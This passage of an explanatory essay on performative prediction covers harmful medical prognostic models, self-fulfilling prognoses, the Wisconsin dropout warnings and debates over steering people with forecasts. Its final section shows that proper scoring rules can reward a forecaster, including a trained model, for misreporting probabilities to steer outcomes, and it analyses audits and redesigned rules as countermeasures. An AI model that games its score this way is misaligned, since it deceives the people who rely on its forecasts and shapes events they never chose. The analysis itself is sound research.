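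van Amsterdam and colleagues also ran simulations, varying the size of the groups, the effect of the treatment and how much that effect differed between groups. Harmful models with a rising AUC appeared even when the treatment had only a moderate effect and that effect was similar in both groups. In some cases the AUC rose by more than 0.1. Such models also appeared when the treatment helped one group and hurt the other, a case in which the theorem doesn't say whether the AUC will rise.

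The simulations show that the problem doesn't require extreme conditions, but they used no patient data, so they don't show how common it is in hospitals. Real doctors also rarely treat everyone or no one, and real models usually use many features. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend the table only for checking a model that a hospital has already deployed without a proper evaluation.

### What calibration can show

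A calibration check would have caught the problem at the cancer centre. The model gave patients with fast tumours a 40% chance of survival, and only 20% of them survived. In general, for each group,

new survival rate − old survival rate = (new treatment − old treatment) × effect of treatment

where treatment is 1 if the group gets it and 0 if not. For fast tumours this is (0 − 1) × 20 percentage points, a fall of 20 points.

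A model calibrated on the old records gives each group's old survival rate as its estimate. It stays calibrated after deployment only if that rate doesn't change, which requires one of the two factors on the right to be zero. Either the group's treatment didn't change or the treatment doesn't affect the group's survival. Van Amsterdam and colleagues conclude that a model calibrated both before and after deployment is useless for treatment decisions, because using it hasn't changed any group's survival rate.

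Poor calibration after deployment shows that something changed, but not that the model caused it, because a new drug or a different mix of patients could have the same effect. Medical researchers also check calibration much less often than discrimination. If the centre retrained its model on the new records, the estimate for fast tumours would fall to 20% and be correct for as long as the centre kept withholding radiotherapy. The model would then be performatively stable and would pass later calibration checks.

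### Predictions that hide their own mistakes

The calibration check works at the cancer centre because the old records show how patients did when everyone got treatment. Doctors don't always have such records. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* (Mertens, 2024) discusses an unconscious patient in intensive care whose brain activity suggests a poor outcome, meaning death or a lasting disorder of consciousness. The doctors withdraw life support and the patient dies, so the prediction comes true whether or not the patient could have recovered.

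Mertens gives four conditions that a prediction must meet to be self-fulfilling:

1. **Credibility.** Someone treats the prediction as credible. A family may trust the doctor, or staff may trust a monitor that displays a prognosis automatically.
2. **Employment.** Someone uses the prediction, for example to decide whether to continue life support.
3. **Employment sensitivity.** What the prediction is about can be affected by that use.
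4. **Realization.** The prediction comes true because of how people used it.

Meeting only some of these conditions isn't enough. Occasionally doctors remove a ventilator and the patient unexpectedly starts breathing. The doctors believed the prediction and acted on it, but it didn't come true, so they learn that it was wrong.

Two of Mertens's hypothetical patients, Avery and Blake, die after doctors withdraw life support because of a poor prognosis. Avery would have died anyway, so the prediction changed how Avery died but not the outcome. Mertens calls this an "operative" self-fulfilling prophecy. Blake would have survived without severe disability, so the prediction changed the outcome, which makes it "transformative". Merton's definition, which requires a false belief, covers only Blake's case.

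Blake's case is clearly worse, but Mertens argues that Avery's matters morally too, because doctors usually can't tell the two apart afterwards. Both deaths make the predictions look correct, so doctors can't learn from either and may repeat the mistake they made with Blake. Someone who knows this feedback is unreliable can be at fault for continuing to learn from it.

A calibration check wouldn't help here. If doctors were withdrawing life support from patients like Blake before anyone built a model, a model trained on their records could be calibrated both before and after deployment. By the theorem, the model would have changed nothing, but the practice it left unchanged might be causing avoidable deaths.

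Doctors could learn more by continuing life support for longer and seeing who recovers. Mertens notes that some doctors avoid acting on these predictions, but that this can significantly harm the patient and others who need the same resources.

### Feedback loops in intensive care

Retraining can make this kind of mistake harder to reverse. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, give a hypothetical example involving ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. A hospital offers ECMO only to patients whose predicted chance of survival is at least 10%. The model predicts 9% for patients with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant, so the hospital doesn't offer them ECMO, and they die. When the hospital retrains the model on these deaths, the prediction falls to 0%.

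If the first estimate had been one percentage point higher, these patients would have received ECMO and some might have survived. Because none of them get ECMO, the hospital would also miss any improvement in the treatment that could help them.

Balcarcel and colleagues also describe a feedback loop that makes a useful model look inaccurate. A model predicts that a patient with sepsis is likely to develop dangerously low blood pressure within six hours. Doctors give fluids and hydrocortisone, and the patient's blood pressure stays up. Over many patients, the model seems to overestimate the risk, and the better the treatment works, the less accurate the model looks. Staff may stop trusting it. If the hospital retrains it without allowing for the treatment, the new model may rate similar patients as low-risk, and doctors may then no longer give them early treatment.

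Balcarcel and colleagues suggest detecting this by recording how often clinicians follow a model's recommendations. If they usually do, a fall in accuracy may be a sign that the model is working. Both loops are illustrations, not measurements from real hospitals. Balcarcel and colleagues also say there is little evidence so far that intensive-care models improve patients' outcomes, and suggest this may be partly because the models don't account for the effects of treatment.

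### Predicting the outcome of each treatment

The cancer centre went wrong by choosing patients for radiotherapy based on their predicted survival instead of how much the treatment would help them. One remedy is to make a separate prediction for each treatment option.

| Tumour | Survival with radiotherapy | Survival without it | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing | 60% | 60% | None |
| Fast-growing | 40% | 20% | 20 points |

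Patients with slow tumours have the better outlook either way, but only those with fast tumours benefit from treatment.

Zezulka and Genin argue that ordinary predictions are ambiguous when people use them to allocate help. "High risk" could mean that the patient is at high risk whatever the doctor does, which suggests treatment is pointless, or at high risk unless the doctor intervenes, which suggests treatment is urgent. A standard model instead estimates the risk if doctors carry on as usual.

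In a well-known study of pneumonia patients in Pittsburgh, those with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying because doctors had been sending them straight to intensive care. If a hospital used predictions based on this data to admit only high-risk patients, it would send people with asthma home, where they would be in much more danger. Zezulka and Genin point out that staff would at least notice this mistake when supposedly low-risk patients began to die. But when a hospital withholds treatment because of a high-risk prediction, the patients' deaths make the prediction look right.

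Separate predictions for each option stay accurate only if announcing them doesn't change how well the options work. A prediction could become inaccurate if a doctor grew complacent after reading that a patient would do well in hospital, or if a patient overheard a frightening estimate and responded less well to treatment. Zezulka and Genin expect such effects to be small if the person choosing the treatment isn't the one providing it and patients are told about the predictions sensitively. In a hospital, though, the same doctor may choose the treatment and provide it.

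The data is a bigger obstacle. The cancer centre had always given everyone radiotherapy, so its records couldn't show that only 20% of patients with fast tumours would survive without it. Records that include untreated patients can mislead, because doctors choose whom to treat. *How to select predictive models for decision-making or causal inference* gives the example of a drug that doctors prescribe only for mild cases, which may make it look more effective than it is. Researchers can correct for this only if they have recorded everything that influenced both the doctors' choices and the patients' outcomes. Randomised trials of the treatment avoid the problem, but they need to be large and include detailed information about each patient.

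Few models meet this standard yet. The review *Artificial intelligence in central nervous system autoimmune diseases* finds that most available models in its field predict how patients will do under their current care, not how different treatments would compare.

Seyedsalehi, Scola and Fazel (2025), in *Precision psychiatry*, object to the claim that psychiatric models are useless or harmful if they don't estimate the effects of treatment. They argue that such models aim only to predict how likely an outcome is. Balcarcel and colleagues accept that a model used only to assess risk may not need to account for treatment effects. But it is difficult to keep a model to that use, because a risk estimate can influence treatment indirectly even when it isn't part of any rule.

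### Testing the decision rule in a trial

Another remedy is to test what happens to patients when doctors use the model. In a cluster-randomised trial, researchers randomly choose which doctors, wards or hospitals get access to the model, then compare patients' outcomes with and without it. With the invented numbers above, about 80 of every 200 patients would survive at centres that used the radiotherapy model, compared with 100 of every 200 at the others, so researchers would see the harm whether the AUC rose, fell or stayed the same.

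van Amsterdam and colleagues consider this the best way to show that deploying a model is safe. Comparing outcomes before and after deployment is easier, but other changes in care over the same period can distort the result.

Trials are expensive and can take years, by which time changes in patients or treatments may have made the model out of date. A model that helps in one hospital may not help in another with different patients or practices. Some trials would be unethical. Balcarcel and colleagues therefore consider randomised trials impractical for models that developers keep updating. Frequent updates can keep a model current, but they can also introduce biases unless developers account for how earlier versions affected treatment.

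### Accurate warnings with little effect

An accurate prediction may also make little difference because people don't act on it or because the help they offer doesn't work. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) studies a system that estimated each middle-school student's chance of graduating from high school on time. The state's education department launched it in 2012 so that schools could help students at risk of dropping out. If the help worked, a high-risk warning would make the outcome it warned of less likely.

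The system labelled students using a threshold of 0.785, with a margin of about 0.03 on either side for uncertainty.

| Label | Estimated chance of graduating on time | Share of students | Share who graduated on time |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | Below about 0.755 | 11% | Under 70% |
| Moderate risk | About 0.755 to 0.815 | 6% | 83% |
| Low risk | Above about 0.815 | 83% | Nearly 97% |

Across about 215,000 students, the estimates had an AUC of 0.80. They consistently understated students' chances of graduating but ranked them well.

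To find out whether the labels helped, Perdomo and colleagues compared students just on either side of each cut-off, who were almost identical apart from their label. They estimated that a high-risk label instead of a moderate-risk one raised the graduation rate by 4.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.0 to 11.6), and that a moderate-risk label instead of a low-risk one raised it by 2.2 points (−2.7 to 7.1). An increase of 4.8 points would be valuable, roughly the gap between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th, but the data are also consistent with no effect. The comparison also provides little evidence about students far below the cut-off, who may have received more help.

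The department recommended, but did not require, that schools help high-risk students first. Staff had to log on to a website to see the predictions, and those in about two-thirds of districts did so regularly. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), the department never told schools specifically how to act on the scores, and nobody systematically recorded what help students received. The researchers therefore can't tell whether schools often ignored the warnings or acted on them in ways that didn't work. As far as they could test, how often schools used the system didn't explain the result.

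Relying more on the estimates could have done harm as well as good. They were more accurate for non-White students than for White students, but this would have put non-White students at a disadvantage. Among students who had an 80% chance of graduating on time, the estimates were about 0.35 for White students and about 0.6 for non-White students. A school that helped the students with the lowest estimates first would have reached these White students before non-White students who were just as likely to graduate on time.

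Perdomo and colleagues found that schools may not need individual predictions to decide whom to help, because information about schools and districts alone could identify students at least as suitable for extra help as those the predictions would select. Five schools accounted for 10% of the state's dropouts. The researchers argue that the main obstacle was students' lack of access to well-resourced schools and neighbourhoods, rather than difficulty identifying those at risk.

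## Does influence on outcomes make a forecast a value judgement?

Wisconsin's education department gave students a high-risk label if their estimated chance of graduating on time was clearly below 0.785. A lower cut-off would have missed more students who went on to drop out, and a higher one would have labelled more who were going to graduate anyway. The right cut-off depends on which mistake is worse, and the estimates can't show that.

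Philosophers have long disagreed about whether scientists can leave value judgements to other people. Brown's *For Values in Science* reports a near consensus among philosophers who work on the question that science can't be free of values and shouldn't try to be, although some still defend the value-free ideal. Two of the arguments against that ideal apply to every forecast, even a forecast of rain, because someone has to weigh the harm that errors would do and choose what to predict. Forecasts that change their own outcomes raise a further problem, because announcing one can amount to choosing what happens.

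### The costs of being wrong

Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists make a value judgement whenever they accept a hypothesis. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so they have to decide when the evidence is strong enough, and Rudner thought this depended on how bad a mistake would be. A scientist should want stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the risk of accepting a false claim or rejecting a true one "inductive risk".

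Suppose a health official has to decide whether to close schools because of a possible epidemic. Closing them when no epidemic comes has a cost A, and leaving them open when one does come has a cost B. If the probability of an epidemic is p, closing has an expected cost of (1 − p)A and staying open has an expected cost of pB. Closing is therefore better when

p > A / (A + B)

An official who thinks B is four times as bad as A should close the schools at any probability above 20%, while one who thinks A is twice as bad as B should wait until the probability passes 67%.

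Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists don't need to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report a probability of 30% and let one official close the schools while the other keeps them open. He added that no single standard of evidence could suit every decision, since the same claim that a vaccine is safe might guide decisions about both children and animals.

This division of labour suits a pure forecasting system well. As long as the forecast can't affect the event, a proper scoring rule rewards reporting the true probability, regardless of how much errors harm the people who use the forecast. By contrast, the Weather Channel's inflated chances of rain suited only viewers who strongly preferred to stay dry.

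Rudner had anticipated the reply and argued that reporting a probability of 30% means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is 30%. This argument isn't very convincing for a forecasting system. A program can calculate 30% without anyone treating that figure as established, and its developers can adjust the number to reflect doubts about the calculation.

Heather Douglas gave a better answer in 2000. She argued that scientists make value-laden decisions well before they calculate a probability. In one of her examples, pathologists examined the same slides of liver tissue from rats exposed to dioxin and disagreed about which ones showed tumours. A pathologist who fears missing a cause of cancer may count the doubtful slides as tumours, while one who fears needless regulation may leave them out. Any probability that a statistician calculates from the counts depends on those decisions.

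*Scientific Models and Decision Making*, a 2024 book by Eric Winsberg and Stephanie Harvard, makes a similar point about models. In April 2020 the biologist Carl Bergstrom used a simple epidemic model to argue that a 30-day lockdown would save more than 5 million lives in India. He assumed that the virus killed 2% of the people it infected. A newspaper article he co-wrote the next month used 0.5% to 1%, and at 0.5% the same lockdown would save only a quarter as many lives. Estimates varied widely at the time, so the 2% figure doesn't show that values influenced his choice. But when the evidence allows several figures, a modeller who thinks underestimating the danger is worse than overestimating it has a reason to choose a high one.

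How far this undermines Jeffrey's reply depends on how many outcomes there are to learn from. The researchers who chose India's monsoon models could compare them over nearly 60 rainy seasons, and a model that leaned towards early monsoons because someone feared late planting would have scored badly. Estimates of COVID-19's fatality rate could not be tested this way, because there had been no earlier COVID-19 pandemics.

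### Choosing what to predict

Even a forecaster with unlimited data has to choose what to predict. Winsberg and Harvard note that some officials deciding on a lockdown in India might only want to know how many infections it would prevent. Others would also want to know about hunger, schooling and deaths from all causes. For them, a model that predicted infections perfectly would still be inadequate, because it would leave out harms they wanted to weigh.

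Van Basshuysen and colleagues raise the same worry about the pandemic models of 2020. The models concentrated on deaths and demand for critical care, which may have made these outcomes more prominent than economic, social or psychological ones and led to worse policy. The hypothetical cancer centre is a starker case, where an accurate answer to the wrong question led to deaths.

The choice of what to forecast reflects someone's interests, but it doesn't bias the answer. If an official asks how many critical care beds a city will need next month, their reasons for asking don't affect which forecast is accurate. People who care about something else can commission a forecast of that, if they have the money and the data.

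### When several forecasts would come true

Jeffrey's reply assumes that a probability exists before anyone reports it. That assumption fails for the newspaper whose forecasts of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 would each come true if published. A regulator who wants to weigh the probability of a bank run against the cost of preventing one has to wait for the newspaper to publish a forecast, which itself determines how many banks will have runs.

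Inductive risk shrinks as scientists learn more, but a newspaper that knew exactly how its readers would react would still have to choose between three accurate forecasts. Any rule for choosing, such as taking the lowest figure or the one closest to last year's, would determine what happened to some of the banks.

Zezulka and Genin group proposals for managing inductive risk with proposals for "optimal steering", because both judge predictions by how desirable their consequences are. For the newspaper, the two are quite different. Managing inductive risk means considering how bad it would be to be wrong about the world, but any of the three forecasts would be correct if published, so the newspaper is choosing which outcome to bring about.

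A forecaster can influence the outcome without facing this choice. The wheat forecaster affected the price of wheat, but only a forecast of $8 would come true. The forecaster could have stayed silent or lied, but an honest published forecast had to be $8. In Record and Pershing's epidemic model, exaggeration lowered the peak, so publishing the accurate forecast means putting honesty ahead of a smaller epidemic. That is also a value choice, but it doesn't change what the honest forecast is.

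### Is it legitimate to steer people with a forecast?

Van Basshuysen and colleagues argue that a model's good effects can count in its favour, even if they make its predictions less accurate. They compare the modeller to a doctor who tells a patient he will probably die of a heart attack within ten years unless he stops smoking, drinks less and exercises more. If the patient changes his habits and survives, nobody thinks the doctor incompetent for being unable to say when he would otherwise have died.

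Van Basshuysen and colleagues limit this to judging models after the fact. They argue against "wishful modelling", which is building or choosing a model because of the effects the modeller hopes it will have. Co-author White summarises the argument in *How models change the world* and gives as one reason that people may disagree about which outcomes are desirable.

Crediting a model with good effects also requires evidence that it had them. In *Contextualist model evaluation* (2023), a study of models in finance, Vergara-Fernández, Heilmann and Szymanowska call for careful historical work to establish how a model's results affected people. This can be hard to do, as the Imperial College report shows.

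Winsberg and Harvard wrote in 2022 that influencing people "is never a legitimate purpose for a model" and that allowing it would be "a serious threat to democratic decision making". Distancing rules have harms as well as benefits, and the public can weigh the two only if it has unslanted estimates of both. A modeller who publishes an unlikely worst case to frighten people into action has already decided that the benefits outweigh the harms. Winsberg and Harvard add that such modellers make this decision without reliable estimates, because they have to rely on their own slanted results.

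In *Austinian model evaluation*, van Basshuysen (2023) replies that this objection applies to deception, and that people can influence others honestly. Economists openly try to change how people behave when they design auctions or systems for matching organ donors with patients. Similarly, a modeller might publish an honest model of how the risk of catching a disease falls as more people get vaccinated, hoping to persuade readers to do so. The model would help readers weigh the benefits and drawbacks. If the modeller exaggerated the risk to persuade more of them, Winsberg and Harvard would be right to object.

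Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a performative use of a model. Ortmann points out that if honest advice like the doctor's counts, such uses are obviously acceptable, and if it doesn't, what remains can look like lying for a good cause. *Performativity Untangled* (2026) notes that scholars have used "performativity" to mean many things.

Van Basshuysen's reply works when there is only one honest forecast, as with vaccination. It doesn't help the newspaper choose among its three honest forecasts. An editor who prints 0.1 to protect the banks deceives nobody about the risk of a run, but still decides on the public's behalf. Winsberg and Harvard's rule doesn't help much either. Even if the editor promised never to choose a forecast for its effects, they would still have to choose one, and that choice would affect the outcome.

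### Four ways to avoid the choice

Ortmann calls it "performative paternalism" when scientists use a forecast to steer people for their own good without their consent. He distinguishes four possible wrongs. The scientists may hide what they are doing, take on a role nobody gave them, misrepresent what they are modelling, or bring about a result that some of the people affected don't want. He then considers four ways scientists might avoid making such choices, and rejects all of them.

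Van Basshuysen and colleagues' own safeguard is to judge a forecast's effects only afterwards. Ortmann objects that a purpose has to concern the future, since nobody can aim today to have gone to bed early yesterday. A more serious problem is that scientists often expect their forecasts to have effects, and the safeguard would require them to pretend otherwise. If they suspect that publishing a forecast will make it come true, presenting it as inevitable would itself be deceptive.

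Ortmann notes that modellers may lack the data to include people's reactions in a model, and that a more complicated model isn't always better. People may also react to the new model in ways it leaves out, which would require a larger model, and so on. The 1954 theorem weakens this last objection, because a forecast at a fixed point already allows for its own publication. Ortmann's main objection, which comes from Donal Khosrowi, one of van Basshuysen's co-authors, is that choosing the model that predicts best still means choosing the outcome that comes with it. The newspaper would have to make that choice even if it had a perfect model of its readers.

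**Ignoring one's own preferences.** Khosrowi shares Winsberg and Harvard's view that models are instruments for gaining knowledge, and proposes a principle called orthogonality, which says that modellers should make choices they would still make if their views about which outcomes are desirable changed. Under this principle, an epidemiologist who favours strict rules should build the same model as one who favours mild rules. Khosrowi would leave it to people with a democratic mandate to decide what to do about the model's effects. Ortmann replies that this again asks scientists to ignore effects they can foresee, and that putting accuracy ahead of those effects is itself a value judgement.

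Orthogonality can still be useful, although the reply shows that it isn't free of values. If a regulator told the newspaper to print the lowest forecast that would come true, the editor's opinions about banks would no longer matter. Khosrowi himself describes the principle as more an aspiration than a solution, and suggests that institutions could be designed to separate modelling from political decisions.

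Winsberg and Harvard prefer conditional predictions, or projections, of the form "if you adopt this policy, infections will do that", which leave the decision to others. This suits a doctor advising a smoker, because the patient alone decides whether to stop. Ortmann contrasts this case with that of an economist who says that there will be a run on a bank if 10% of its customers withdraw their money. No single customer controls whether that happens. If the economist repeats the claim often enough, customers may become so nervous that withdrawals by 5% are enough to start a run, and the original projection will be wrong.

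Someone also has to choose a projection's conditions. *Scenario Design for Infectious Disease Projections* notes that projections don't usually include the probability of their conditions, so readers may assume that the modellers' chosen scenarios are the realistic options. In an emergency, there may be no time to set out the options. Ortmann cites a philosopher's defence of the single firm recommendation that British scientists gave ministers in March 2020.

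### When doing nothing also has effects

Ortmann concludes that scientists sometimes can't avoid making a choice for other people. His example is the "tragedy of the commons", a model from game theory. In this model, every country gains by continuing to emit greenhouse gases whatever the others do, so they all end up worse off. In 2014 the UN's climate panel expressed high confidence that climate change has this structure. The philosopher Matthew Kopec suggested that the model may be self-fulfilling, because governments that believe cooperation is irrational won't cooperate.

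Ortmann and Walter Veit had earlier argued that if Kopec is right, researchers should switch to a more hopeful model. Some alternative models allow cooperation to grow as countries deal with each other repeatedly. Others include the benefits a country gets from cutting its own emissions, such as cheaper energy and less dependence on imported oil. Ortmann and Veit think the evidence doesn't favor any one of these models, so a researcher may consider the models' effects when choosing between them.

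Ortmann argues that once a model is affecting people, researchers can keep using it, say nothing, or replace it. Each option affects the outcome, and researchers can't get everyone's consent to any of them. Since they have to choose one, at least one must be justified even without that consent.

The argument depends on Kopec's suggestion, which is plausible but hard to test because governments had many other reasons to keep emitting. It also deals only briefly with the option of telling people about the effect. Ortmann doubts that a document like the climate panel's summary for policymakers would have room for this, but a warning that a pessimistic model might discourage cooperation would take only a sentence. Even if researchers can't avoid making some choice, that doesn't show which choice is right or give them permission to hide it. Ortmann accepts this and wants open discussion of which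 value judgements are legitimate.

Van Basshuysen has since argued, in *Performative Power in Science*, that the problem is power, and he worries about representations with great influence and little scientific merit. One example is a 2010 paper by the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff, which linked public debt above 90% of GDP to negative growth. Governments used it to justify spending cuts before a graduate student and his co-authors found a spreadsheet error and other flaws. Van Basshuysen's remedies include more varied hiring and a wider range of people advising governments, so that a weak result is less likely to dominate.

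More competition might well have exposed the debt paper sooner. It would help less with the bank-run forecasts, because we can't choose between them on scientific merit. If one newspaper printed a forecast of 0.1 and a second printed 0.9, the number of runs would depend on which one readers believed.

### A predictor that values nothing

A forecaster's output can determine what happens even if the forecaster has no preferences. When the newspaper retrained its forecast each month, the starting figure determined whether about 10% or about 90% of banks ended up having runs. The retraining procedure had no preference for either result, and a programmer might have typed in the starting figure without knowing that it mattered.

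The resulting forecast embodies a value choice, because more than one forecast would have been accurate, a feature of the system determined which one the newspaper published, and people had a lot to lose from the difference. This would be true even if the starting figure were picked at random, since the developers would then have treated 10 bank runs and 90 as equally acceptable. It would be misleading, though, to call the forecast a value judgement by the program, because the program doesn't make judgements.

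Ortmann's argument applies to these developers even though he wrote it about scientists. They can keep publishing the forecast, change it or withdraw it. Withdrawing it isn't neutral, because 40% of the banks would have runs if the newspaper printed nothing. Van Basshuysen thinks scientists should be held responsible for the foreseeable harms of what they publish, while journals, the press and political institutions share responsibility for how much influence it has. By that standard, programmers are to blame if they have seen the response function, but hardly to blame if they couldn't have known that the starting figure mattered.

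The developers could also give a bank regulator all three forecasts and let the regulator choose, which would at least leave the decision to someone with a mandate to make it. The developers would then have to decide how much to tell the newspaper's readers. If depositors learn that a forecast of 0.9 would also have come true, they may react less calmly to a forecast of 0.1, which may then no longer be correct.

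## Does rewarding accuracy reward steering?

The newspaper that retrained its forecast each month printed the latest figure. An idealised forecaster, human or machine, would instead know how readers would react to every possible forecast and publish the one with the highest expected score. Whether real training produces anything like this is a separate question, but the idealised case shows that a proper scoring rule rewards more than honesty once forecasts affect outcomes.

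### What an honest forecast earns

Since a forecast p gets one score if the event happens and another if it doesn't, its expected score is a straight line when plotted against the true probability q. Let G(q) be what an honest forecaster expects to earn by announcing q when the true probability is q. (This G is unrelated to the retraining step G(θ).) If the rule is proper, no other forecast does better than the honest one, so none of the straight lines rises above G, and the line for p touches G where q = p. A curve that rests on top of straight lines in this way is convex, meaning that it bends upwards like a bowl. For a smooth rule, each line is a tangent to the curve:

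S(p, q) = G(p) + G′(p)(q − p)

where S(p, q) is the expected score and G′(p) is the slope of G at p. Gneiting and Raftery showed in 2007 that every proper scoring rule comes from a convex function in this way, and Oesterheld and colleagues base most of their proofs on it. For the quadratic score,

G(q) = 1 − 2q(1 − q)

Because of the bowl shape, honest forecasts of near-certain events score higher on average than honest forecasts of uncertain ones, as in the earlier rain example. Under the quadratic and logarithmic rules, the lowest point is at 50%. A lopsided rule can have its lowest point elsewhere, so that only forecasts near 0%, or only those near 100%, score well. But under any strictly proper rule, an honest forecast that lies between two others scores lower on average than at least one of them.

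Unlike a rain forecaster, the newspaper's forecaster can change q, because q is now R(p), the probability of a run after the newspaper announces p.

### The best-paid forecast of a bank run

The table applies the quadratic score to the newspaper's readers, using the same response function as before.

| Forecast announced | Probability of a run | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.081 | 0.838 |
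| 0.03 | 0.082 | 0.844 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.820 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.520 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.820 |
| 1 | 0.946 | 0.892 |

Honest forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 receive the same expected score, but a false forecast of 1 receives the highest. Switching from 0.1 to 1 raises the expected score by 0.072 and the number of runs by about 85.

The most alarming forecast earns the best quadratic score because of how these readers react, not because the score rewards bank runs themselves. After a forecast of 1, only 5.4% of banks avoid a run, whereas after the best low forecast, about 0.03, roughly 8% still have one. A low forecast could have earned the top score if readers had found it more reassuring.

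To see why exaggeration pays even in small amounts, consider how the expected score changes as the forecast rises slightly from p:

rate of change = G″(p)(R(p) − p) + G′(p)R′(p)

Here R′(p) is how strongly the outcome responds to a small change in the forecast, and G″(p) is the curvature of G. The first term rewards learning, and the second rewards steering the outcome toward values where honest forecasts score higher.

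If a forecast would be accurate once published, R(p) = p and only the steering term is left. A newspaper that raises such a forecast from 0.90 to 0.91 loses just 0.00003 of its score through inaccuracy, because the penalty grows with the square of the error. It gains about 0.01 because runs become more predictable. A small enough exaggeration therefore raises the score unless the steering term is zero, which happens if the forecast is at the bottom of the bowl or if small changes in the forecast don't affect the outcome.

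### How often, and by how much?

Oesterheld and colleagues proved a formal version of this argument. Suppose the forecaster maximizes a smooth, strictly proper score, and the response function is drawn at random from a smooth distribution that doesn't favour any particular value or slope. Then, with probability 1, no forecast strictly between 0 and 1 is both correct and score-maximizing. A correct forecast in that range could maximize the score only if it happened to fall exactly where the steering term vanishes.

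Real responses to predictions needn't look like random smooth curves. In the loan example, the bank charged the high rate whenever the estimate was above 15%, so small changes in the estimate usually had no effect, and exaggerating slightly would only have made it less accurate. An honest 5% scores 0.905 and an honest 30% scores 0.58, so the highest-scoring estimate was honest and also better for the applicant. But if the applicant would default with probability 40% at the low rate and 95% at the high one, and the cut-off were 50%, an honest 95% would score 0.905 and an honest 40% only 0.52. A cut-off removes the reward for small exaggerations, but the model still scores higher when its estimate falls on the side where the outcome is more predictable.

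The response function also limits how inaccurate the best-paid forecast can be. Setting the rate of change to zero gives, for a best-paid forecast between 0 and 1,

error = |R′(p)| × |G′(p)| / G″(p)

where the error is the distance between p and R(p). At 0 or 1 the error can't be larger than this. For the quadratic score, the right-hand side is the strength of the response multiplied by the forecast's distance from 50%. If raising the forecast by ten percentage points never moves the outcome by more than two, the best-paid forecast is off by at most ten points.

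A forecaster can greatly change an event's probability and still make only a small error. Suppose that a forecast of p makes the probability of an event R(p) = 0.06 + 0.9p. Only a forecast of 60% would match the resulting probability, and it scores 0.52. A forecast of 100% scores 0.92 and is off by just four points, but it makes the probability 96% instead of 60%. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that as the slope of R approaches 1, the gap between the highest-scoring forecast and the only accurate one can approach 100 percentage points.

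They also ran simulations with the quadratic score to see how large the errors typically are. With two outcomes and a probability that rose linearly with the forecast, the worst error matched the bound for slopes up to 0.5, where it reached 25 percentage points. It shrank for steeper slopes, because a steeper response brings the probability closer to the forecast, even when the forecast is extreme.

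For events with five possible outcomes, they generated 1,000 random linear responses and dropped 52 that took too long to compute. They measured error as the straight-line distance between the announced probabilities and the actual ones. The average error was 0.10, the same as if two of the five probabilities were off by seven points each. A quarter of the errors were above 0.138. The errors depended somewhat more on how lopsided the correct forecast was than on how strongly the forecast influenced the outcome.

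These responses came from a random number generator, so the simulations don't estimate how large a real forecaster's errors would be. They do show that errors of five or ten points can occur without a carefully chosen example like the newspaper's.

### Can audits or better rules fix it?

An employer who suspects a forecaster of exaggerating might audit the work. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) adds such audits to a model in which a forecast moves the event's probability part of the way towards the forecast. The expected audit penalty grows with the size of the misreport. Chan proved that under any smooth, strictly proper scoring rule, the honest forecast still doesn't earn the highest expected reward, however severe the penalty, unless the event's original probability is 0%, 50% or 100%. Near the honest forecast, the audit penalty is tiny for the same reason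 the scoring penalty is.

Audits do reduce the exaggeration. If the original probability is 60% and the outcome moves a quarter of the way towards the forecast, the best forecast under the quadratic score is 65% without audits. In Chan's formula,

exaggeration = α(2p − 1) / (A + 2 − 4α)

where p is the original probability, α is how far the outcome follows the forecast, and A is the strength of the audit. With A = 1 the forecaster announces 62.5%, and with A = 9 it announces 60.5%.

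Chan's solution is to stop rewarding accuracy. If the forecaster gets a fixed salary and risks a penalty only for misreporting, its best strategy is to report honestly. This is plausible for human experts, but Chan points out that it is unclear how to penalize an algorithm. To detect misreporting, the auditor also needs some independent idea of the true probability, and an inaccurate forecast may look as plausible as an accurate one.

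Auditors would also have to decide which probability counts as the true one. In another of Chan's models, extreme forecasts make the outcome less certain, as when a candidate's supporters stay at home because victory seems assured. If the original probability is 90%, announcing 90% lowers it to about 64%. Chan still treats 90% as the honest report, although the forecast that would match the probability after its announcement is about 78%. Readers would be better off here with a rule that didn't reward reporting 90%.

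Another approach is to redesign the scoring rule so that it penalizes exaggeration more heavily. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that this works for events with two outcomes if there is a known limit on how strongly the outcome responds to the prediction. Their rule is exponential, with G(p) proportional to e^(Kp). The ratio G′/G″ is then 1/K everywhere, so the error is at most the strength of the response divided by K, and a large enough K makes the error arbitrarily small.

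Such a rule is hard to use in practice. If the outcome can move by half as much as the forecast, keeping the error below one percentage point requires a K of 50. A given small misreport then lowers the expected score about 4,000 times as much when the true probability is two-thirds as when it is one-half. A model trained with this rule could become much worse at forecasting evenly balanced events, and an employer would have to pay a human expert enormous sums for some forecasts and very little for others. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that every rule that achieves such accuracy has this problem to some degree.

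The exponential rule also does not make the forecaster neutral between outcomes. An honest forecast scores better the higher the probability it gives, so the newspaper's forecaster would announce a figure close to 0.9. Developers could reverse the rule by replacing p with 1 − p, and the forecaster would then announce a figure close to 0.1. It would be almost honest and have an incentive to prevent runs, which might be what the developers want, but they would have chosen that outcome themselves.

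With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can keep the error arbitrarily small. Even when forecasts have little influence, the possible error is at least proportional to the strength of that influence. The proof relies on the forecaster being able to misreport in more than one direction. For example, if a bank might survive, be taken over or fail, a forecaster could misstate the split between takeover and failure in a way that changes the bank's chance of survival, and could gain more points from that change than it loses through the misstatement. With two outcomes, a forecast and its effect can only move along the same line, so a single well-chosen curve can keep the error arbitrarily small.

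Boeken and colleagues get around the problem by scoring a forecast against the share of many outcomes instead of against each outcome separately. If the newspaper gives the same forecast p to n similar banks and a share s of them have runs, its penalty is

(s − p)² − s(1 − s)/(n − 1)

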